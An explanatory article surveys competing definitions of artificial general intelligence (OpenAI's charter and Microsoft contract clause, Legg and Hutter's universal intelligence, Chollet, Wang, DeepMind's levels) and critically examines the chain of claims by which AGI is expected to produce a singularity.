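# Artificial general intelligence: its definitions, and the claim that emergent capabilities will add up to a singularity

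## What is AGI, and how is it supposed to lead to a singularity?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability at or above the human level. People disagree about how broad the ability must be and which humans to compare it with. AGI is a goal rather than a particular machine or method, and many of the largest AI organisations are working towards it. Some people who follow their work expect AGI to bring on a singularity, a period of technological change too fast for humans to predict or control.

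### Narrow and general AI

Most AI has been narrow, meaning that engineers built each system for one kind of task and it could do nothing else. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, is superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins, but that is its only task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, excludes such systems from its account of superintelligence because they are narrow. Superintelligence, in the report and in most other uses, means greatly exceeding human performance in nearly every domain.

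People can easily confuse the breadth of a system's abilities with their level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, distinguishes them with two examples in an interview with Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general because a user could ask them about anything, even though they could barely write a coherent paragraph. He complains that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or something about consciousness or souls.

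### Language models, scale and benchmarks

Large language models are behind the present excitement about AGI. A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the program takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next word, then adjusts each parameter slightly to make that word more likely. Developers repeat this across a large part of the internet. In the next stage, post-training, they train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. They can also let the finished model use more computation on each question and connect it to outside tools.

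Training a model on the narrow task of predicting the next word can give it a wide range of abilities, because the task takes more than a knowledge of grammar. To continue the sentence "The capital of Mongolia is", a model also needs a fact about Mongolia, and sentences about chemistry or tax law likewise require facts about those subjects.

The scale of a model is its number of parameters, the amount of its training data and the computation used to train it. Developers usually increase all three together. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that general-purpose models do consistently better on broad tests as they grow. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Better chips have increased computation per dollar by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and spending on hardware has grown by a factor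 of about 2.5 a year. Algorithms have also improved, so the same result takes roughly a third of the computation it took a year before. Together, the three factors (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25) increase "effective compute" about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would increase it by a factor of ten billion. Each factor is uncertain, as Genewein and colleagues warn, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty.

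Researchers describe what a model can do in terms of capabilities, which this arithmetic doesn't measure. A capability is something that testers can show an AI system doing, usually reported as a success rate on a set of tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In ARC-AGI, a well-known benchmark that the computer scientist François Chollet released in 2019, the system has to work out the rule behind patterns of coloured squares on a grid and complete a new one.

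Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) compares benchmarks to student exams. Either may overstate ability if the test-taker has seen the questions in advance. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to the test data while building a model that then did well on it. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Science News that companies' benchmark results are reasonable for comparing models but not very informative about real-world performance.

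### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. The paper discusses how self-replicating factories and automated arms production might upset the military balance. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do nearly any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. These systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

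This paper, the first text to use the term AGI, also connects it with a singularity. Gubrud discusses the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's idea that AI systems with human-equivalent knowledge and reasoning could help improve themselves, and so produce an explosion of intelligence beyond human understanding. But Gubrud also expected AI to develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence", and doubted that reaching the human level would be much of a milestone.

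Hardly anyone noticed when Gubrud coined the phrase. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about broadly capable AI. Its working title was "Real AI", according to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. That title was bound to annoy people because narrow AI is real AI too, as Goertzel conceded in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site Huxiu, adds that the researchers Pei Wang, Peter Voss and Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the discussion. About three years later, Gubrud pointed out in an online forum that the phrase was his, and Legg remembers the group responding, more or less, "who are you?"

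Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, 2024) that the name AGI caught on among researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue had lost sight of the field's original aim. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the name as an insult to other researchers, and notes that some of the supposedly lesser work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance the field.

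Goertzel never thought the name "AGI" was accurate, and admits that "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general." Every real system has limits and handles some kinds of problem better than others. Goertzel still holds that some systems are more general than others. But if generality comes in degrees, somebody has to choose how general a system must be to count as AGI. The obvious choice is the human level, which Goertzel told Musser is "an arbitrary point".

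The term then moved from research into business, where for a while a great deal of money depended on it. Huxiu traces this through OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor. Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology once OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI, but the agreement never clearly defined AGI. In 2023 the companies added a second trigger, profit on the order of $100 billion, and in October 2025 they agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration. In April 2026 they dropped the AGI condition and set fixed dates instead. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra that September, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. When a reporter asked whether this was the formal announcement, Brockman replied that AGI no longer had any bearing on the Microsoft agreement and had become more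 of a mission, or a spiritual concept.

### The argument in six steps

The expectation that AGI will end in a singularity rests on a chain of claims:

1. AGI is a definite endpoint, which AI systems will at some moment reach.
2. New capabilities emerge as AI systems grow.
3. Enough of these capabilities add up to general intelligence.
4. The total arrives as a sharp transition and not as a gradual rise.
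5. AGI then improves AI, each round of improvement speeds up the next, and the loop sets off a singularity.
6. All of this will happen soon.

This six-step argument is a reconstruction. Different people defend different steps, and few assert all of them. Genewein and colleagues cover nearly the whole route, from larger models through AGI to self-improving AI and a possible singularity, but they treat each stage as uncertain and doubt that there will be a single large jump. The philosopher Dan Williams's numbered summary of what many people in AI safety believe begins only at the fifth claim.

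OpenAI's old contract is the clearest example of treating AGI as a definite endpoint, because a board can declare AGI, and a panel can verify it, only if there is a threshold to meet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already moved away from this view by 2024, when he told an interviewer that AGI no longer seemed like "a moment in time".

The claim about emergence comes from Jason Wei and colleagues. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reported abilities that smaller models lacked and that appeared suddenly and unexpectedly in larger ones. It left open whether making models larger still would produce more of them. Researchers have since argued over how much of the suddenness comes from the way the tests are scored, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) recounts.

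Agüera y Arcas is the best-known defender of the claim that capabilities add up to general intelligence. In a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig of Stanford University, he argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view, language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it also gains a much wider competence. But if AGI had arrived by 2023, it was barely articulate, and no singularity came with it. His argument therefore supports the third step but is a problem for the fourth and fifth. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a survey of AI and neuroscience, connects growth to AGI more directly, though conditionally. It suggests that if general-purpose reasoning keeps emerging with scale, steering the growth of models may be a promising way to build more general ones.

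The idea of a sharp transition is most closely associated with Vinge. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes the usual plot of Vinge's stories, based on an idea of the mathematician I. J. Good, in which AI passes a certain threshold of capability and becomes godlike almost at once. The suddenness comes from AI improving itself, not from skills adding up beforehand, so someone could consistently expect steady progress up to the threshold and an explosion after it. The fourth step, as it stands, would require many capabilities to arrive at about the same time, before any self-improvement began, and far fewer people defend that claim.

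Belief in a "fast takeoff" that ends in a singularity is widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety advocates, Smith writes in introducing *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a sceptical guest post by Naam (2026). *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a version driven by self-improvement, in which AI automates most of the work of building better AI within a few years, the feedback speeds up progress, superintelligence follows quickly, and the world changes radically soon afterwards. This version doesn't mention AGI. It needs AI that is good at AI research, which is a narrower requirement than broad human-level ability, so a person could reject the first four steps and still expect the fifth.

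The word "singularity" also has a stricter meaning in mathematics. A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant growth rate and is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the quantity, which on paper becomes infinite at a finite date. Genewein and colleagues point out that only hyperbolic growth contains a true singularity, although people use the word for any very rapid takeoff, and that frictions in real systems typically slow growth long before the infinite point.

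In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, though he grants that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less useful as a result. Vinge expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030.

### Two separate criticisms

Critics say that the concept of AGI is too unclear for anyone to tell whether the forecast has come true, and that the forecast rests on faith rather than argument or observation.

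Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, complains that AGI lacks clarity, calling it a "fuzzy cloud" of a concept whose various definitions may be met years apart. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025) complains that belief in AGI rests on faith. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, he calls a machine that is smarter than people and can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". Critics often make both complaints, but neither implies the other.

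People can forecast badly even when the concept is clear. Williams recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of good predictions, estimated the chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Everybody knew what a gold-medal score was, but the superforecasters put the chance at 2.3%, and an AI system reached that score in July 2025.

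A vague concept can still have clear cases. A pocket calculator is not AGI by anyone's definition. Genewein and colleagues reserve the word "superintelligence" for systems that, in virtually every field, reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. A definition of AGI that excluded such a system would be strange. A prediction that one will exist by 2030 can therefore turn out true or false, regardless of where the lower boundary of AGI lies.

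The two complaints also need different answers. A stipulated definition would answer the complaint about clarity, but only arguments and evidence can answer the one about faith, and the evidence changes. In December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objected that no AI architecture had ever shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement. Eleven months later, Williams cited a METR assessment which found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. People still run that process, so it is not the autonomous self-improvement that the paper said was missing. But it is directly relevant to whether the forecast has any support, though it does not clarify what "AGI" means.

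## How do the main definitions of AGI differ?

AGI has many definitions, and a system could satisfy one but not another. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort the best-known definitions by two questions. The first is whether the AI must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: all tasks, all the important ones, everything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do.

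Whether a definition of AGI is based on performance or learning can change which systems rank higher. Suppose one system has the skills of every accountant, translator and programmer but can't learn anything new, while another starts with no skills but can master any trade in a month. The first would rank higher under a definition based on performance, and the second under one based on learning.

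### Paid work as the yardstick

The best-known definition of AGI, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A program that drafted excellent contracts but needed a lawyer to direct every step would not qualify because it isn't autonomous. The definition doesn't require a system to be conscious, think as humans do, or learn anything new.

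*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that company definitions leave it unclear whether the system has to beat the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over everyone. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* adds that testers may be unable to measure performance at real work until somebody deploys the system, and that legal or ethical concerns may hold back deployment.

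The charter also doesn't explain how to count "most". Imagine an economy of 60 cleaners earning $30,000 a year, 30 clerks earning $50,000 and 10 lawyers earning $400,000. An AI that outperformed only the cleaners could qualify if we count workers, because cleaners are 60% of the workforce, but they earn only about 25% of the wages ($1.8 million out of $7.3 million). If we count wages instead, an AI that outperformed only the clerks and lawyers could qualify, with about 75% of the wages but 40% of the workers.

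Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI and defines it economically. In his "Economic Turing Test", as Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI agent passes for a given job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that transformative AI has arrived once AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

The list of jobs still changes if it is weighted by pay. When machines do a job cheaply, people earn less from it, and it makes up a smaller part of the valuable work left for humans. If testers keep updating the list to match what people are still paid for, AI could take over one occupation after another without ever doing "most" of the work on it. Fixing the list at a certain date would solve this, but the charter gives no date. Goldfeder and colleagues raise a similar problem, calling the definition impossible to assess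 because testers would need to check the system against an ever-growing set of tasks.

The definition is also a poor fit for the forecast of a singularity. AI research is a tiny share of all paid work, so a system could outperform humans at most jobs and still be useless at improving AI.

OpenAI hasn't always used the charter's wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that doesn't mention autonomy or work. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the company's public definition as doing most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a human, which leaves out manual work and lets an AI qualify by only matching people.

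In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine passes by convincing a judge that it is human, with an "employment test". According to an extract that the Foresight Institute reprints, AI programs would have to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do. Nilsson's lecture slides list receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer among the jobs, but also manual jobs such as housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a system would need a body, or at least control of one, to do them all.

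Measuring the fraction of jobs an AI can do is more informative than a yes-or-no test, and a fixed list of jobs keeps the standard from changing. The weakness is that the measure counts only whole jobs. An AI that could do 90% of the tasks in every job but never the last 10% would score zero, although it would have transformed the economy.

When the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013, they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is easier to satisfy than the charter's definition in one respect, because the machine only has to equal humans. But a typical human can't practise most professions, so matching one at surgery, for example, would be an absurdly low standard. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical surgeon, which would be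 a very high standard, but their wording permits either reading.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft gave legal force to the charter's definition of AGI, with all its gaps. The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when a system met this definition, according to Fortune, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

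In December 2024, The Information revealed a profit condition set in 2023, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The Decoder more carefully describes this condition as an addition to the requirement to outperform humans at most valuable work, although people often describe it as OpenAI and Microsoft's definition of AGI.

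As an added condition, the threshold could only delay a declaration of AGI. Profit also depends on prices, costs and competitors, so a very able system that many companies could copy might never earn $100 billion, while a narrow system with a monopoly might. Fletcher and Khan ask how anyone would establish that the AI itself had "generated" the profit. The reported condition refers to an ability to generate profits, so someone would have had to judge a system's future earnings.

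When the companies added the expert panel in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced some terms that would depend on the panel's decision:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would cover models built after AGI. Fixed dates had therefore begun to replace AGI in the contract. The announcement did not include the definition the panel would apply. The following February, Microsoft (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed, but the statement did not include the definition either.

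Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. In its 27 April announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", and that Microsoft would have a licence through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the clause was no longer in effect, and The Decoder reported the same.

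This history is some evidence that the economic definition is hard to use when a lot depends on the answer. But the companies also had business reasons to prefer dates. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other cloud providers, and both companies wanted to know what they would owe each other in 2030. OpenAI also puts less emphasis on AGI in its 2026 principles than in its 2018 charter, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*.

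### A mathematical definition

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who proposed the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter sought a definition that would apply to any possible machine without referring to humans or jobs. They wrote that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

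An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is anything that responds to those actions with an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns a reward depends on the environment, so the same set-up can describe chess, a job or a maze.

Legg and Hutter's example is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses whether the toss will produce zero, one or two heads, and wins the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count of the results will notice and switch to another guess. An agent can therefore do well across many versions of the game only if it learns.

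To compare agents, Legg and Hutter had to decide how to add up rewards over time. They imagine one agent that quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, before it learns to earn 1.0. The quick agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. The usual solution is to discount future rewards at a fixed rate, but then the choice of rate would determine which agent was more intelligent. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, so the balance between early and late rewards is part of each environment.

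Legg and Hutter also limit the environments to those that a computer program could simulate. There are still infinitely many of these, so an average cannot weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. They argue that intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

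The complete measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1. K(μ) measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum runs over all environments, and each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight.

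An example with two environments shows how strong this weighting is. If the simple environment has K = 3 and the complicated one has K = 10, their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. Agent A scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0 in the complicated one. Agent B scores 0.5 in the simple environment and 1.0 in the complicated one.

- Agent A: 0.9 × 1/8 + 0 × 1/1,024 = 0.1125
- Agent B: 0.5 × 1/8 + 1.0 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.0635

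Agent A scores as much more intelligent than B, although B is competent in both environments and perfect in the harder one. To overtake A, B would have to master 52 environments as complicated as the harder one while A still failed them all. Simple environments contribute most of the total score, but most of what people value in human intelligence, such as running a hospital or writing a novel, takes place in very complicated ones.

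The result also depends on the programming language used to write the programs, which theorists call the reference machine. A language with a built-in command for the complicated environment could describe it in 3 bits and might need 10 for the simple one. A and B would then score about 0.0009 and 0.1255, so B would win easily. The lengths of the shortest programs in any two general-purpose languages can differ only by a limited amount, but that amount can be large enough to reverse a ranking like this one. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore depends on someone's choice of language, even though it doesn't use humans as a standard.

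Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. A shorter candidate may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will eventually produce the right result. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can approach the value but never finish the calculation. They acknowledge that this makes the measure hard to turn into a practical test.

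*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. The objection is serious because the weighting almost entirely determines the result in the example above. People's preference for simple explanations in intelligence tests doesn't show that success in simple environments should count for more.

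Universal intelligence is a scale that doesn't specify which score counts as AGI. To use it as a definition of AGI, someone would have to choose a threshold, and nobody can compute the obvious one, a human's score. Its main value is theoretical, because it shows that one can define intelligence precisely without mentioning humans, and how many choices that takes.

### Learning as the yardstick

Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for the resources used to build or run an agent. An agent that had practised for a million years would get the same score as one that had never practised if they earned the same rewards. François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI benchmark, objects to measuring intelligence by performance alone, because developers can "buy" performance with enough training data. In 2019 he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Goldfeder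 and colleagues quote the full definition, which accounts for what was built into the system, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience.

By Chollet's definition, a program that reaches a given strength at chess after a hundred games is more intelligent than one that needs ten million, provided that the first program didn't start with more built-in chess knowledge. The second program may have learned a great deal about chess while showing little ability to learn something else.

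The inputs are hard to measure. Testers can count the games used to train a chess program, but a language model is trained on a large part of the internet, so they may not know whether it is solving a new kind of puzzle or recalling a similar one. Chollet designed ARC-AGI to reduce this problem by using puzzles that need little prior knowledge. But an efficiency score doesn't define AGI until someone specifies how efficient a system must be and on which tasks. The definition also ignores economic effects, so a system that had slowly and expensively learned every existing profession would score badly on Chollet's measure even though it would change the world.

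Pei Wang, another participant in the discussion that produced the name AGI, counts a system as intelligent if it can adapt to its surroundings despite having "insufficient knowledge and resources" (Wang 2019, quoted in Fletcher and Khan). In real situations, nobody has all the relevant facts or unlimited time to think. A program that finds the best move in a game by checking every possibility isn't intelligent in this sense, however well it plays, because it works only where knowledge and computing power are sufficient.

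Wang's definition excludes calculators and search engines for a good reason, and it describes the conditions in which people live. But it sets no level of ability, since a rat also adapts to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, as does a bee to some extent. Deciding when a system of this kind had reached the human level would require a further standard.

Fletcher and Khan find that researchers' definitions generally emphasise adaptation, transfer to new problems and action under constraints, while large AI companies' definitions compare AI with human performance. Google's, for example, is AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The difference affects how people interpret news of progress. A model that passes another professional exam has moved closer to AGI as Google defines it, but Chollet would first want to know how much exam material the model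 had been trained on.

### Levels of AGI

A group at Google DeepMind that included Legg tried to avoid a single threshold. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, classify AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with humans. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises the performance levels as follows:

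| Level | Name | Performance required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | On a par with an unskilled person, or slightly better |
| 2 | Competent | No worse than the median skilled adult |
| 3 | Expert | In the top 10% of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso (later renamed "Exceptional") | In the top 1% of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Each performance level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a narrow system at the virtuoso level. Morris and colleagues count a system as general only if it can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), AI systems of around 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI" on this scale.

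The levels are based on six principles, two of which address problems in the charter's definition. One is to judge a system by its potential rather than its deployment, so an AI that could do a job counts even if the law forbids anyone to employ it. Another is to focus on the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint. If that is right, the argument for a singularity is mistaken in its first step, that AGI is a definite endpoint. Anyone who announces that AGI has arrived would also have to say which level they mean.

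The table divides performance into six levels but generality into only two, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this. They propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between narrow and general, for systems that handle diverse and complex tasks in several fields but are not general.

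Adding more columns wouldn't settle which tasks belong on the list. A general system at level 2 must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on "most" tasks, so its rating depends on whether the testers include a hundred kinds of office work and one kind of conversation, or one kind of office work and a hundred kinds of conversation. Fletcher and Khan consider this the central unsolved problem of the scheme. *Levels of AGI* is best understood as a format for stating claims about AI that doesn't specify the tasks. Google DeepMind has since tried to specify them with a framework based on human cognition, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

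In 2024 OpenAI had a different scale with five levels, which placed AI that helps with inventions at level 4 and AI that does the work of an organisation at level 5. Fortune (2024) questioned where AGI belonged on it. OpenAI's levels describe different roles, whereas DeepMind's describe how well a system performs compared with people, so there is no simple way to convert one scale into the other.

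Legg has also named a lower boundary, "Minimal AGI", which an artificial agent reaches when it can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. It doesn't need a body or the abilities of exceptional people. The definition is easy to relate to everyday life, since a system fails if it keeps making mistakes that would surprise us in an ordinary person. But "typically" leaves open whether to count tasks that people can do only after training, a choice similar to Müller and Bostrom's. For example, most people can learn to drive or keep accounts, but far fewer can do either without training.

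Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, sets a much higher standard, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he had suggested testing for this by training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Passing would be strong evidence of originality, because the theory couldn't be in the training data.

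As a definition, though, the test would be both too hard and too narrow. Almost no human could pass it, so failure wouldn't show that a system was below the human level. A system built only for theoretical physics might pass but be unable to do ordinary tasks such as planning a holiday. The experiment would also be difficult to run fairly, because far less text survives from 1911 and earlier than today's models learn from, and the people designing the training would know which theory they were hoping to see. Legg and Hassabis founded the same laboratory, but their standards are so far apart that they could agree on everything a system could do and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

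### Is any intelligence general?

All these definitions assume that a machine could sensibly be called "general". Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, deny this. They argue that even humans are specialists, adapted by evolution to a limited set of tasks, and that we overlook the tasks we are bad at. For example, they argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, seems good at chess only because other people are so bad at it. An ordinary computer can run a program that plays far better than he does.

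The mathematical part of the argument uses the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. No algorithm does better than any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a program is given the digits 0, 0 and has to predict whether the next one is 0 or 1. If all three-digit sequences of 0s and 1s are equally likely, half of those that start with 0, 0 continue with 0 and half with 1, so no rule can be right more than half the time. A program can do better only if some sequences are more likely than others and its rule happens to predict the more likely ones.

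Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy that spreads it over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist will beat it. They conclude that definitions covering every task are infeasible, and that definitions covering only human tasks or valuable tasks are inconsistent because they call something limited general. They therefore reject universal intelligence as infeasible and Hassabis's definition as inconsistent.

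In 2025, Hassabis and Musk accused people who claim that humans aren't general of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain, like a computer, can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that a real person's memory, attention and lifespan are too limited to handle more than a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

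They are right about that, but it doesn't make the definitions useless. The theorems treat all possible problems as equally likely, and nearly all of those lack the learnable patterns found in the problems people care about. Medicine, law and engineering also share features such as language, arithmetic and cause and effect, so one system can be good at all of them. The theorems don't apply even to Legg and Hutter's measure, because it gives simple environments more weight. It also scores agents on how much they achieve, without requiring them to do well everywhere.

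A system can therefore be called general without being able to do every task, just as "waterproof to 50 metres" is a useful description of a watch that would fail at greater depths. Ben Goertzel likewise treats generality as a matter of degree. A definition of AGI needs to state a range of tasks, and the OpenAI charter and Morris and colleagues' levels are at least attempts to do so.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that they are only arguing about a word. They answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that believing human intelligence is general has led researchers to pursue the overly modest goal of imitating humans. This may be a good reason to choose a different goal, but it is not a reason to think that a system meeting the charter's definition is impossible.

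One proposed alternative to AGI is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. It would be measured by how quickly it learns new tasks. Applying this definition still requires a list of which tasks are important, just as definitions based on "economically valuable" work require a list of which work counts. The goal is more ambitious than most definitions of AGI because it asks for superhuman results across everything important, presumably including AI research, so adopting the new name would do little to reassure people who worry about a singularity.

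### What each definition requires

The definitions differ most on whether an AGI needs a body and whether it must keep learning after its release. An AI without a robotic body could pass Morris and colleagues' standard for general systems but would fail part of Nilsson's test. An AI that never learned anything after its release could in principle satisfy the charter but not Chollet's or Wang's definition. "Not stated" in the table means that the definition's wording doesn't settle the question.

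| Definition | Autonomy | Embodiment | Learning | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter and the 2019 contract | High | Not stated; depends on whether manual work counts | Not required | Most economically valuable work |
| The $100 billion condition | Not stated | Not stated | Not required | None; one profitable product could be enough |
| Nilsson's employment test | As much as each job needs | Required for manual jobs | Only what the jobs involve | Jobs that people ordinarily do |
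| Müller and Bostrom's high-level machine intelligence | As much as each profession needs | Not stated; some professions are manual | Only what the professions involve | Most human professions |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | The agent chooses its own actions | Not required | Needed in practice to score well | All computable environments, with simple ones counting most |
| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | Not stated | Not required | The thing measured | Whatever range of tasks the tester specifies |
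| Wang's adaptation under limited resources | Not stated | Not stated | Required | An environment that the system doesn't fully know |
| Morris and colleagues' general levels | Rated on a separate scale | Not required | Required, including new skills | A wide range of non-physical tasks |
| Legg's Minimal AGI | Some, since it describes an agent | Not required | As much as people typically manage | Cognitive tasks that people can typically do |
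| Hassabis's 1911 test | Not stated | Not required | Discovery of a new theory | One problem, as a sign of wider ability |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Not stated | Not stated; physical tasks can count | Required, and fast | Everything important that humans do, and some things they can't |

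## Has AGI already arrived?

People have claimed that AGI has arrived, or nearly arrived, since at least 2023. That year, according to Scientific American, Microsoft researchers declared that OpenAI's model GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, although *A Definition of AGI* later gave GPT-4 an AGI score of only 27%. The claims made in 2026 were less tentative. In February four academics argued that AGI already existed, and in September the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia both said it was here.

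### The case in *Nature*

The academics made their case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*. They start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can, and conclude that current language models qualify "by reasonable standards". They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think it is enough that some cases are clear, such as humans having general intelligence and pocket calculators lacking it. The philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes them at length in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

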